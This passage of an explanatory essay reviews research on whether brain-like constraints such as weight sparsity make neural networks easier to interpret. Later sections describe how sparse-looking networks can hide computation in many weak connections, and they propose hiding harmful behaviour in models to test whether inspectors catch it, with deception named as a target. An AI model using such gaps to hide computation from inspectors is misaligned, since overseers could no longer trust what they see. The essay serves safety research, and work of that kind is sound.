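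Training networks to rely on coarse detail made them slightly more robust. Their similarity matrices mostly matched those of the human visual areas about as well as an ordinary network's did, though one version of the training modestly improved the match in two areas. The networks trained on brain responses matched much better, which is partly expected because the researchers had trained them to match those same areas.

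Shao and colleagues changed the training images, not the networks, so this comparison does not test whether physical limits produce human-like representations. They suggest that building the preference for certain scales into the architecture might work better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that copying a feature of brain-like networks will produce the rest of the representation.

Training a network on human data can make its representations more like people's without making them easier to interpret. Units can mix several factors without changing the matrix of similarities between inputs, so a network could represent the same inputs as similar that people do and still have no unit that tracks a single concept.

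### Whether developers would keep a costly limit

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this gap, but they do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to match the most capable models.

Developers can remove a penalty from a loss function, whereas a brain's energy limit is unavoidable. A company competing on the ability of its AI systems would have a strong reason to remove a penalty that multiplied its costs. Developers are more likely to keep limits that add little cost. For example, many networks already use non-negative units and a penalty on squared weights, although these alone do not make large networks easy to understand.

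Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. In the quotation-mark task, they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. This method would let a developer keep the dense model, but the supervisor would have to trust the translation.

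### Hidden computation and oversight

A limit can also make a network look simpler than it is. Liu and colleagues draw each connection with a thickness proportional to its weight, and they note that the drawings look sparse because people can't see very thin lines. A thousand connections of weight 0.005 could together contribute as much as one of weight 5. If the connections are equally long, the penalty is also the same, so it doesn't discourage using many weak connections.

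Setting weights to exactly zero avoids that problem but leaves others. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They also warn that treating apparently redundant nodes as one can hide features that share those nodes. A single unit can encode several values through its level of activity, as the unit for nesting depth does, so counting connections does not measure everything the network encodes.

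The evidence is therefore strongest that limits can produce tidy circuits, and only in small models. Some evidence suggests that limits can also produce units for familiar concepts, but this result depends on the data and comes largely from tasks whose factors the researchers defined in advance. Human data can make a network treat inputs more as people do, which is a different kind of progress. None of the experiments above tested whether people could use the resulting networks to catch dangerous behaviour.

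Researchers could test whether a brain-like limit makes models easier to understand by training matched models with and without it, hiding a harmful behaviour in both, and comparing how often inspectors find it. Inspectors would also need to examine some models without a hidden behaviour, to measure false alarms. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of important cases, such as deception or refusal, to provide evidence that a system is safe. The sparse model would need to match the dense one on the inputs that trigger deception, but developers may not know which inputs those are.
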